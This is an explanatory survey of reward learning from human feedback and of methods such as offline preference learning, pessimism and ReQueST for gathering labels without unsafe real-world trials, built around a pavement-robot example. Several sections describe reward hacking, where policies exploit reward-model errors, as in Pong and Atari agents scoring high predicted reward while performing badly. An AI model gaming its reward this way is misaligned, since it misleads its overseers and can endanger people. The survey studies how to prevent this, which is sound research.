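# Gathering reward feedback without executing unsafe policies in the world

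## Why new reward labels can require dangerous behaviour

Reward learning methods train machines on tasks whose goals nobody can write down as a formula. People judge examples of behaviour, a statistical model learns to predict their judgements, and the machine trains on the predictions. These methods are hard to use where the machine can do damage, because the judgements that would most improve the model often concern behaviour that nobody has yet seen. For example, before people could judge how a delivery robot behaves when it brushes past a pedestrian, somebody would ordinarily have to let it brush past one. Researchers have tried several ways of getting such judgements without letting the machine act dangerously, and they disagree about how far to trust simulators and people in place of real trials.

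### Policies, reward models and preference queries

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to another state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair. The goal of training is to find the policy whose trajectories have the highest average total reward.

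In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to express good scrambling as a function of the robot's sensor readings. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with higher stakes, intensive care, where clinicians may be able to say which course of treatment went better even if they can't put a number on each dose. The usual substitute is a reward model, a function fitted to human feedback that predicts how good a state, action or trajectory is.

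The feedback often takes the form of preference queries. A person watches two segments (clips of one to two seconds, in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues) and says which is better. To learn from the answers one needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

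$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the answers people gave as probable as possible (minimising a cross-entropy loss). Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even on easy comparisons.

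Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations instead of judgements. Given recordings of an expert at work, it searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores better than the alternatives. In the offline version, the learner uses only the recordings and never acts in the world, which makes the method attractive for driving or healthcare. But it has two problems. First, many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and they can lead to different policies once the setting changes, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) explains. Second, the recordings have limited coverage, meaning they contain only some of the states and actions that a policy could produce. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), a recent offline method, is designed to handle this limitation. A reward learned from such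 data can misguide the agent in states the experts did not visit, which Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call "reward extrapolation error" in *CLARE*. For example, recordings of good drivers include very few collisions, so they provide little direct evidence of how bad a collision is.

### Why the labels have to follow the policy

Even when a reward model fits its labels well, those labels cover only states that some earlier policy or person happened to visit. When a training algorithm changes the policy to earn more predicted reward, the new policy visits other states, where the model has to extrapolate and will predict some rewards too low and others too high. An underestimate only makes the policy miss an opportunity, because training steers it away from states with low predictions. But training steers the policy towards states with overestimated rewards, and stronger optimisation finds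 more of them. When a policy scores highly on the reward model through behaviour that people would rate badly, the result is reward exploitation, which many papers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

Neural networks make this worse. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for this field, notes that modern networks usually consist of piecewise linear units and so extrapolate linearly far from their training data. A predicted reward that rises gently across the recorded range can keep rising beyond it for this reason alone.

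Labels on the states that the current policy visits correct the reward model's errors once the policy starts to exploit them. The exploit appears in the policy's trajectories, a person rates it poorly, and the reward model's prediction falls, so training no longer reinforces it. Errors in states the policy never visits can be left uncorrected. This takes much less labelling than getting the reward right everywhere, but people have to keep labelling as the policy changes.

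Christiano and colleagues built their system around this idea, as a loop of three processes that run in parallel. The policy acts in its environment while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward. The system picks pairs of segments from the latest trajectories and asks a person to compare them. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its updated predictions are used to train the policy. With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. About 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no ready-made reward existed.

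They also tried making every query at the start of training, but performance was poor. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to odd behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, looked at the same failure more closely. Their agents learned nine Atari games from expert demonstrations plus up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps of play. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from its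 first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the training curves show predicted reward climbing while the real game score collapsed. Most labels in the study came from a program that read the true score, so human error is an unlikely explanation.

Each frozen reward model had been trained on labels collected over one agent's full training run. Those labels were good enough for that agent but not for the next one, which took a different route through the game. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen feedback. When labelling continued during training, performance sometimes dipped while predicted reward rose, but the dips were temporary.

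In later work on language models, new labels also helped a great deal, but they solved the problem less completely. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and policy training four times, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. A larger model stood in for the human judges. After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point fell to negative scores with the judge, whereas after four rounds they stayed positive. Keeping all the old labels alongside the new ones worked best. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained at the end in every variant they tried. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), so larger ones may level off at a different point.

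### A robot passes a pedestrian

In all of these experiments, bad behaviour did little harm. Losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge hurts nobody, and a bad paragraph can be thrown away. The loop depends on this, because the behaviour has to occur before anyone can label it. A hypothetical case shows what happens when the behaviour is dangerous.

A robot travels along a pavement and passes a pedestrian at a gap of $g$ metres. A wide detour wastes time, so closer passes are better as long as they are safe. The recorded passes have gaps between 1 and 3 m, and people's labels on them fit a predicted reward of $10 - g$. The true reward is the same down to 0.5 m, but below that it is −100, because the robot is then hitting people or about to.

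| Gap | In the recordings? | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | yes | 7 | 7 |
| 1 m | yes | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 m | no | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 m | no | 9.7 | −100 |
| 0 m | no | 10 | −100 |

The true reward is highest at a gap of 0.5 m, but the optimised policy chooses $g = 0$, where the predicted reward is 10 and the true reward is −100.

More comparisons between gaps of 1 to 3 m cannot fix this, because the predicted and true reward functions imply the same choice probabilities in that range. For example, under both functions, a person prefers a 1 m pass to a 3 m pass with probability 88%. Ten thousand more such comparisons would increase the reward model's confidence in $10 - g$ but leave the policy at a gap of zero.

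One label at 0.3 m would reveal the error if a person rated that pass at −100 when the model predicted 9.7. A single comparison is weaker evidence. The mistaken model gives a probability of about one in three that a person prefers a 1 m pass to a 0.3 m pass, so one such answer could be noise. If five people independently gave that answer, the probability under the model would be about 0.4%, and all five could watch the same clip. A single recorded pass is therefore enough. But recording it in the world requires sending the robot within 30 cm of a pedestrian, which means a near or actual collision.

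Approaching the limit slowly would not help. If the robot moves inwards by 10 cm at a time and receives a label after each pass, the labels are 9.1, 9.2, 9.3, 9.4, 9.5, and then −100. The first five labels give the robot a reason to move closer and no indication that the next step will be so heavily penalised.

Real people may do better than this, because someone watching a pass at 0.6 m might well be alarmed and say so. Such a pass is a near-unsafe state, meaning that it is harmless in itself but a person can see that an unsafe state, which is itself a harm, is close. In some tasks, people get no such warning. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot gripping a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the switch from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous.

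The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argues that feedback on what an agent has done is "only reactive", and that preventing unacceptable outcomes requires a reward model that is accurate on states the agent has never visited. Eight years later, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same difficulty. A self-driving car that learned by trial and error in the real world would have to bump into a post before it learned to avoid one.

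### When the harm occurs

A method that prevents harm at one stage may still allow it at another, so data collection, training and deployment need to be considered separately. The robot could hit the pedestrian at any of these stages. During data collection, a driver might deliberately steer the robot to within 0.3 m of the pedestrian so that the recordings include a close pass. During training, a policy that learns in the street might try $g = 0$ and receive its label only afterwards. A policy that learned only from the harmless recordings might cause no harm until it is deployed with $g = 0$.

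Rahtz and colleagues counted violations at each stage in a simulated 3D arena with an open edge, where an agent had to collect apples without falling off. Human contractors recording exploratory play fell off a few times despite instructions to avoid the edge. A conventional reinforcement learning agent had to fall more than 900 times during training, even in the best case, before it learned not to. That agent received the true reward, including a penalty for each fall, so errors in a reward model did not cause the falls. Because the penalty came only after a fall, the agent had to fall to learn from it.

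Deployment is the hardest stage to check in advance. Rahtz and colleagues point out that if an agent is trained only on recordings and no simulator is available, there may be no way to estimate its safety without running it and risking an accident. Kazantzidis and colleagues add that an agent trained without harming anyone can still do harm later if the reward model has missed a safety requirement.

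The stages also differ in how often harm recurs. Recordings can serve many purposes, and Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* that the harm from any unsafe states visited while collecting them can be spread over all the tasks that later use the data. Harm in training recurs with each new task that an agent learns by trial and error, and harm after deployment continues for as long as the machine is in use.

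Researchers have developed four main answers. The first is to label only recorded behaviour, which creates no new danger, and to compensate for the missing labels with pessimism, which means choosing a policy using low estimates of its value wherever data are scarce. The second, which Reddy and colleagues call ReQueST, is to fit a simulator to the recordings and ask people about hypothetical behaviour inside it, so that any collision with a pedestrian is only simulated. The third, available when engineers know the physics well enough to write the simulator themselves, is to let the policy crash there and have people label the crashes. The fourth is to run the policy in the real world beside a person who can take control before a collision, and to use that person's interventions as feedback.

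## Labelling only recorded behaviour

The simplest way to avoid dangerous trials is to run no new ones and have people label segments of existing recordings. The machine learns both its reward model and its policy from those recordings. Any harm from the recorded behaviour has already happened, and replaying a clip causes no more. The method also doesn't rely on a simulator, which might show the robot safely passing someone it would have hit in reality. And because the training algorithm can check which states and actions the recordings contain, it can keep the new policy close to behaviour whose consequences people have already seen.

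### Replaying recordings

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes a version of this approach called OPRL. It cuts the recordings into short segments, asks a person to compare a few random pairs, and fits several neural network reward models to the answers, each from a different random starting point. It then repeatedly searches the recordings for another pair to ask about, refitting the models after each answer. After the last query, the models predict a reward for every recorded step, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the labelled recordings without acting in the world.

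OPRL can pick each pair of segments at random (uniform sampling) or use an acquisition function, a score of how useful a label would be. The score that worked best was disagreement between the reward models. If a fraction $p$ of them predict that the person will prefer the first segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when they all agree and peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly.

Shin and colleagues compared choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random on five simulated tasks, using a program that read the true reward in place of a person. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true rewards gets 100. With 10 to 15 comparisons, disagreement scored 93.5 in a small maze, against 78.2 for random pairs, and 86.4 against 71.6 in a larger one. On a traffic-merging task it did worse than random pairs, scoring 89.0 against 110.1. Each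 figure averages only three training runs, and some of the gaps depend heavily on the kind of average used. With one that gives less weight to outliers, the lead in the larger maze shrinks from 15 points to less than 1. Pace and colleagues later found a clearer benefit from a similar rule, which chooses pairs by uncertainty. To come within 20 points of the best possible score in a grid world, it took 66 comparisons, while random pairs took 105. On a simulated running robot, it took 71 and random pairs took 108.

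OPRL can also produce behaviour that no recording shows in full, by joining pieces of different recordings. In one test, Shin and colleagues started from 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 of the 200 steps in the recordings, and 111 under the learned policy. In a pilot study, all six participants taught a simulated robot to circle an open maze, although no recorded segment contained a complete circuit.

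The experiment closest to a safety test used a maze with a region that the supervisor wanted the robot to avoid. After 25 actively chosen queries, the policy took a detour around that region. But in the recorded data, the robot had travelled between random goals throughout the maze, so OPRL could presumably show the supervisor clips from inside the forbidden region. The equivalent for the pavement robot would be clips of collisions.

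Choosing queries by disagreement about rewards can waste them on behaviour that no good policy would produce. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets more out of each query by choosing pairs of segments whose relative long-run value is most in dispute. With ten queries per task, it averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks and 56.8 on six maze tasks, compared with 30.4 and 27.1 for OPRL. Its queries still cover only recorded behaviour, and the reward model can greatly overestimate the reward for anything else.

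### Pessimism about rewards

The usual remedy is pessimism. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the case where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Labels pin down the weights well for features that people have often compared and poorly for the rest. Their method therefore scores a policy $\pi$ by a low estimate of its value:

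$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \; - \; f \cdot \lVert \bar\phi_\pi - v \rVert_{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}}$$

$\hat\theta$ holds the fitted weights, $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average features, and $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. The first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a penalty that is large when the policy differs from the reference in ways that few comparisons covered. $\Sigma$ summarises that coverage, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the formula stable. The factor $f$ reflects overall uncertainty and shrinks as labels accumulate.

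Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which pessimism is essential. A policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used to fit the reward. This happens because an action that people have hardly ever compared can look best by luck. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

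Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to reward models of any form, including neural networks. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every candidate reward model that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one does. It scores each policy with whichever of these is least favourable to it, then picks the policy with the highest score:

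$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal R} \; \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb E_{\tau \sim \mu}[r(\tau)] \Big)$$

$\mathcal R$ is the set of surviving reward models and $J(\pi; r)$ is the policy's average total reward under model $r$. The subtracted term is the average reward of some reference behaviour $\mu$, usually the recordings. It is subtracted because comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so the labels can be used to show that a policy beats the recordings but not to establish its absolute score. With high probability, the chosen policy does at least as well on average as the reference behaviour.

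This guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. In the pedestrian example, a reward that follows $10 - g$ down to a gap of 1 m and then plunges fits the recorded labels exactly as well as $10 - g$ does. If the candidates include it, every pass closer than 1 m has a very low worst-case reward, and the robot stays at 1 m. But if the candidates are all straight lines, enough labels will eliminate everything except $10 - g$, and the pessimistic policy drives into the pedestrian. The designers can't tell from labels on recorded passes whether the candidates include the true reward.

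### What the guarantee depends on

Pace and colleagues analysed OPRL combined with this kind of pessimism. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by no more than

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \underbrace{H R_{\max} C_T \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{N_o} \log \frac{H \mathcal N_T}{\delta}}}_{\text{transition term}} + \underbrace{2 \alpha \kappa \, C_R \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{N_p} \log \frac{\mathcal N_R}{\delta}}}_{\text{reward term}}$$

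The transition term is the loss from not knowing exactly what follows each action. It falls as the number of recorded steps $N_o$ grows, and rises with the trajectory length $H$ and the largest possible reward $R_{\max}$. The reward term is the loss from not knowing exactly what people want, and it falls as the number of comparisons $N_p$ grows. $\mathcal N_T$ and $\mathcal N_R$ measure how rich the two sets of candidate models are, while $c_T$ and $c_R$ are constants. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some choices are so one-sided that a change in reward barely affects the answer. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 when pairs are chosen at random and at most 1 when they are chosen by uncertainty, so an advantage from uncertainty-based choice is possible but not guaranteed.

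The two coverage coefficients, $C_T$ and $C_R$, matter most for safety. $C_T$ compares how wrong a model of the world's transitions could be along the best policy's path with how wrong it is on the recordings. Similarly, $C_R$ takes the uncertainty about how people would compare the best policy's trajectories with reference ones and divides it by the uncertainty about pairs drawn from the recordings. If $C_R$ is ten times as large, achieving the same bound requires a hundred times as many comparisons. If the recordings lack something that the best policy does, the coefficients can be infinite, and then no number of labels gives a guarantee.

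The pavement robot is in this position because its best pass is at 0.5 m and the recordings include none closer than 1 m. Zhan and colleagues' result is more useful here because it lets the designers compare the robot with any policy that the recordings do cover, so they can hope to match a 1 m pass.

Recordings can also cover single steps well but whole trajectories poorly. If drivers independently make the right choice half the time at each of ten steps, only one recording in 1,024, on average, contains all ten right choices. Zhan and colleagues prove that when people compare whole trajectories, good coverage of single steps isn't enough. In the worst case, no method can learn a near-optimal policy from such data, however many comparisons it gets. Comparing short segments should ease the problem, though their theorem doesn't address that case.

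Even a small bound would leave some danger, because it limits only an average. If the pavement robot collides on one pass in a thousand, its average reward falls by only about 0.1.

### How large a penalty?

FREEHAND's worst-case search is generally too hard to compute, so practical methods subtract a penalty from the predicted reward instead. Pace and colleagues calculate this penalty by training several networks, measuring how far their predictions differ, and multiplying the difference by a weight that the user has to choose.

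The choice can determine the outcome. The closest pass in the pavement robot's recordings is 1 m. Suppose its designers subtract a fixed number of points for each metre closer than that.

| Gap | Predicted reward | After penalty of 5 per metre | After penalty of 0.5 per metre | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 m | 9.5 | 7 | 9.25 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 m | 9.7 | 6.2 | 9.35 | −100 |
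| 0 m | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | −100 |

With a penalty of 5 per metre, the robot stops at 1 m and earns 9, although it could safely have earned 9.5 at 0.5 m. With a penalty of 0.5 per metre, the score is highest at a gap of zero, so the robot drives into the pedestrian. The behaviour changes at a penalty of 1 point per metre, the rate at which the predicted reward rises as the gap closes. No penalty of this form makes the robot stop at 0.5 m, because nothing in the recordings distinguishes 0.5 m from 0.3 m.

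In a problem this simple, the designers would notice that the policy had left the recorded range and raise the penalty. In a problem with thousands of dimensions, they depend on the machine's own estimate of its uncertainty. Pace and colleagues show that the penalised score is a true lower bound on a policy's value if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, but acknowledge that nobody can work out the exact settings their theory calls for. Disagreement between networks could fail badly as an uncertainty estimate here. If every network extends the same straight line past the data, they all agree at 0.3 m, and the penalty vanishes where it is most needed.

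### Stretching a few unsafe recordings

Recordings of unsafe behaviour would let a method be more selective about what to avoid, but there are usually few of them. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) tries to make better use of a small number. It starts with a policy that performs its task well but unsafely, along with 100 safe recorded trajectories and 20 unsafe ones.

At each state in a recording, PREFINE samples an action from the current policy. It treats the recorded action as better if the recording is safe, and the sampled action as better if the recording is unsafe. Training then makes the preferred actions more likely, using direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models that needs no separate reward model. A second term imitates the safe recordings so that the policy can still do its task. Verma and colleagues call a recording with all its actions replaced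 by sampled ones a counterfactual trajectory, although its states are unchanged. PREFINE doesn't predict where the sampled actions would have led, and no person judges them.

In simulation, the starting policies broke the safety limit on all 12 tasks, while the PREFINE policies kept within it on 11. Reward fell sharply on some tasks, from 0.95 to 0.41 for one policy controlling a rolling ball. The assumed rankings are also noisy. On Verma and colleagues' measure, about 62% of comparisons on one running task still had contradictory safety labels late in training, as did 38% on a walking task. They argue that the method depends on recordings that cover the policy's surroundings reasonably well.

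PREFINE therefore needs less unsafe data, but it still needs some. The 20 unsafe trajectories came from a simulator, which also supplied the safety labels. For the pavement robot, somebody would first have to find 20 recordings of collisions or very close passes.

### Can a policy stay within the records?

None of these methods can get labels for a danger that the recordings don't contain. Their defenders can reply that this doesn't matter if the policy never departs from the recorded behaviour. A robot that always passes at a distance of 1 m or more is safe even if its reward model is very wrong about passing at 0.3 m.

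There is good evidence for this reply. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on deliberately wrong rewards, such as zero everywhere or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On many standard datasets the policies still performed well and behaved safely. They explain that pessimism gives a policy a long-run incentive to stay where the data are, which leads to good behaviour if the data mostly contain good behaviour. They prove that this works for suitable data. Shin and colleagues saw the same effect on recordings of an expert running robot, where training with a constant reward gave a score of 511, compared with 468 for the true reward.

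But the effect depends heavily on the data. In Shin and colleagues' larger maze, where the recordings cover travel to many different places, replacing the true reward with a constant cut the score from 135 to 31. Yang and colleagues used robot-arm recordings in which only 5% of the data came from a scripted policy for the task, compared with 100% in the earlier survival-instinct experiments. Zero rewards scored 29 on a sweeping task, while OPRIDE scored 79. Zero rewards also beat OPRL's learned rewards on three of the four tasks for which they report both, so a reward model built from ten comparisons can be worse than having no reward model. The reply is therefore most convincing for recordings of a narrow range of good behaviour, where preference labels add least.

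Keeping a policy within the recorded behaviour is also difficult. Verma and colleagues trained one set of policies purely to copy the safe trajectories, and these still broke the safety limit on 6 of the 12 tasks, probably because small copying errors add up and carry the policy into states where it has no example to follow.

Other people's actions can also put a machine in a state that its recordings don't cover. If a child steps towards the pavement robot, the gap may shrink to 0.3 m however carefully the robot kept its distance. A penalty of 5 per metre would at least give the robot a reason to back away. But suppose it can escape only by swerving onto an empty verge or into the path of a cyclist, and no recording shows either. The penalty may be the same for both because they are equally unfamiliar, so the robot needs a reward model that is accurate in unrecorded states to choose between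 them.

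## Asking people about behaviour from a learned simulator

The pavement robot needs to learn whether it is worse to swerve onto the verge or towards the cyclist. Most people could tell immediately if they watched clips of both. A simulator trained on the robot's recordings might produce those clips without putting a cyclist at risk. Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) around this idea and tested it on small problems, with a program giving feedback in place of a person. In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues tried it in a 3D world with paid human labellers. The simulators in both papers look crude by 2026 standards, but newer methods still build on ReQueST's design.

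### From recordings to a reward model

ReQueST begins with recorded trajectories, which need no labels. It fits a learned simulator to them in two parts. One part gives the probability of each starting state $s_0$, and the other gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. Multiplying these probabilities together gives a score $p_\phi(\tau)$ for a whole trajectory $\tau$, so the logarithm of the score is a sum:

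$$\log p_\phi(\tau) = \log p_\phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\phi(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$\phi$ stands for the simulator's parameters. A high score means the trajectory resembles what happens in the recorded environment. The formula doesn't include how likely anyone is to choose the actions, so it doesn't penalise a strange action as long as its predicted consequences are ordinary. This is useful because dangerous behaviour often consists of actions that no careful driver would take.

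Predicting images pixel by pixel is hard, so for visual tasks an encoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers. The simulator predicts the next list, and a decoder turns each prediction into a picture that a person can watch. For the video game Car Racing, the encoder reduced each 64-by-64-pixel colour image to 32 numbers.

ReQueST then generates a short hypothetical trajectory, and the person labels every transition in it as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks, each with a different random starting point, learn to predict the probability of each label. The reward model averages the four predictions and converts the result into a reward:

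$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c \,\in\, \{\text{good, unsafe, neutral}\}} p_\theta(c \mid s,a,s') \, R_c$$

$\theta$ stands for the networks' parameters. The labels determine which states count as unsafe, and the designers decide how bad that is by choosing the values $R_c$. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues used 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. If the average prediction is 10% good, 20% unsafe and 70% neutral, the reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -1.9$. For Car Racing they used 10, −1 and 0, so that the car would not drive too cautiously. With these values, ten steps off the road cancel out the reward for one new patch of road.

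After each batch of labels, the networks retrain on everything collected so far and ReQueST generates new trajectories. Some queries show the behaviour with the highest predicted reward and some the lowest, so the person can see what the reward model has learned before any machine acts on it. The person decides when to stop, and Reddy and colleagues suggest doing so when both kinds of query look right and the clips on which the networks disagree would also be hard for a person to judge.

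### Four kinds of query

Reddy and colleagues' abstract describes the queries as "what if?" questions. Ideally, each query would maximize the value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the final agent. Nobody can compute this for a realistic problem, because it requires averaging over every trajectory the best policy might produce after each possible answer. ReQueST instead uses four simpler acquisition functions and generates a separate trajectory for each.

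| The query maximises | Fault it is meant to find |
|---|---|
| Predicted reward, $J_+$ | Bad behaviour with a high predicted reward |
| Disagreement between the networks, $J_u$ | Situations that the labels so far leave open |
| Low predicted reward, $J_-$ | Missing or mistaken examples of unsafe behaviour |
| Novelty, $J_n$ | Unlabelled regions where the networks may agree and still be wrong |

Asking a person about the simulated behaviour with the highest predicted reward can reveal reward exploitation before a policy acts on it. The pavement robot's reward model predicts $10 - g$ for a pass at a gap of $g$ metres, so the highest-scoring clip shows the robot touching the pedestrian. A person labels the clip unsafe, and training on that label stops the reward model from scoring contact highest.

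Queries that minimise predicted reward would initially show the robot making a very wide detour, because $10 - g$ is lowest there. A person would label the detour neutral. But once the reward model has learned that contact is unsafe, the same search produces collisions, which give the networks more examples of what to avoid. Reddy and colleagues include $J_-$ because unsafe examples are otherwise rare and networks learn poorly about classes with few examples, not because they regard it as a measure of information.

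The disagreement score measures how far each network's label probabilities are from the average of all four, using the KL divergence, and averages the result over the clip. Like other disagreement scores, it misses mistakes that all the networks share, although a reward-maximising query could still find them. The novelty score does not use rewards. It measures how far the clip's encoded states are from those people have already labelled. This helps most at the beginning, when the networks have been trained on too few labels for their agreement to mean much.

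### Realistic or informative clips

A search that maximised only $J$ could produce clips of impossible events. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

Here $J$ is one of the four acquisition functions, $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the simulator's score for the trajectory, and the designers choose the weight $\lambda$. The search adjusts both the states and the actions by gradient ascent, repeatedly nudging each number in the direction that raises the total.

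Suppose the pavement robot starts 1 m from a pedestrian, and ReQueST uses the reward-maximising function $J_+$ to choose among three hypothetical clips of ten steps each. The log probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Clip | $J_+$ | $\log p_\phi$ | Total, $\lambda = 0$ | Total, $\lambda = 1$ | Total, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays 1 m away | 90 | −5 | 90 | 85 | 40 |
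| Closes in by 10 cm a step until it touches | 95.5 | −7 | 95.5 | 88.5 | 25.5 |
| Jumps to the pedestrian in one step | 100 | −60 | 100 | 40 | −500 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the person sees a robot that teleports. With $\lambda = 10$, they see an ordinary pass like those in the recordings and learn nothing about the reward model's mistake. Only $\lambda = 1$ produces the clip they need to label. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because the probability term penalizes anything missing from the recordings, whether it is physically impossible or merely rare.

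Reddy and colleagues also tried a variant, labelled $\lambda = \infty$, that adjusts only the actions and takes each following state from the simulator. The label is slightly misleading because the actions still maximise $J$, which an infinite weight would make irrelevant. In the example, this variant could produce the gradual collision but not the jump.

### Planning with the simulator

When the person is satisfied with the reward model, ReQueST deploys an agent that plans by model predictive control. From the current state, the agent runs many possible action sequences through the simulator and adds up the predicted rewards along each one. It picks the sequence with the highest total but carries out only the beginning. Then it observes where it has ended up and plans again. In Reddy and colleagues' version, the agent in state $s$ takes the action

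$$a_0^* = \arg\max_{a_0} \max_{a_1, \ldots, a_H} \; \hat R(s, a_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat R\big(\mathbb E_\phi[s_t \mid s, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}],\, a_t\big)$$

$H$ is the planning horizon, 500 steps in the navigation task and 50 in Car Racing. $\mathbb E_\phi$ is the simulator's average prediction.

If the pavement robot is heading for a pedestrian, any plan to continue straight on leads to a simulated collision. The reward model gives such plans a low score, so the robot starts on a plan that steers around the pedestrian. If the pedestrian stops, the next round of planning starts from their new position. Frequent replanning also limits the simulator's errors, which build up with each simulated step, because every round starts from a real observation.

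*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) argues that planning with the simulator is a better choice for deployment than methods that learn by trial and error, because the agent can anticipate an unsafe state and avoid it. But the agent then depends on the simulator for planning as well as for queries, and an error that would only waste a label in a query can cause a real collision in a plan. Planning with average predictions adds another risk. If a pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right, the average prediction leaves them standing in the middle, with a seemingly clear path on either side.

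### Digits, navigation and Car Racing

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, using a program that gave correct labels. Two comparison methods had to act in the training environment to obtain behaviour for labelling. One acted at random, and the other followed the policy that maximised the current reward model, much as in Christiano and colleagues' original loop. Results are averages over three runs.

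Recognising handwritten digits involves no danger and no planning, so this task tested only the choice of queries. The training environment contained the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment 0 to 4. The comparison methods could query people only about digits from the training environment, and did badly on the test. ReQueST generated its own images and did much better. But Reddy and colleagues had simplified the experiment by fitting the image generator to all ten digits. It could generate a 3 because its data contained thousands of unlabelled 3s.

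The navigation task provides the main evidence about safety. An agent moves around a square with a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. In training, it starts at the lower left and soon finds the goal, so it rarely goes near the trap. In the test, it starts at the upper right and has to get past the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods' reward models detected none, and their agents fell into the trap 75% of the time. Leike and Reddy's published curves show ReQueST reaching the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of trials, so some agents seem to have avoided the trap without completing the task.

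The sequence of queries shows how the reward model improved. The model's first demonstrations contained neutral states at the lower left and good ones a little further up and to the right, inside the goal. It extrapolated that states even further in that direction would be better, the same kind of mistake the pavement robot made. The first reward-maximising queries therefore landed in the far upper right corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral. After a few more rounds, these queries clustered inside the goal and the reward-minimising ones inside the trap, while the disagreement queries lay along the edges of both.

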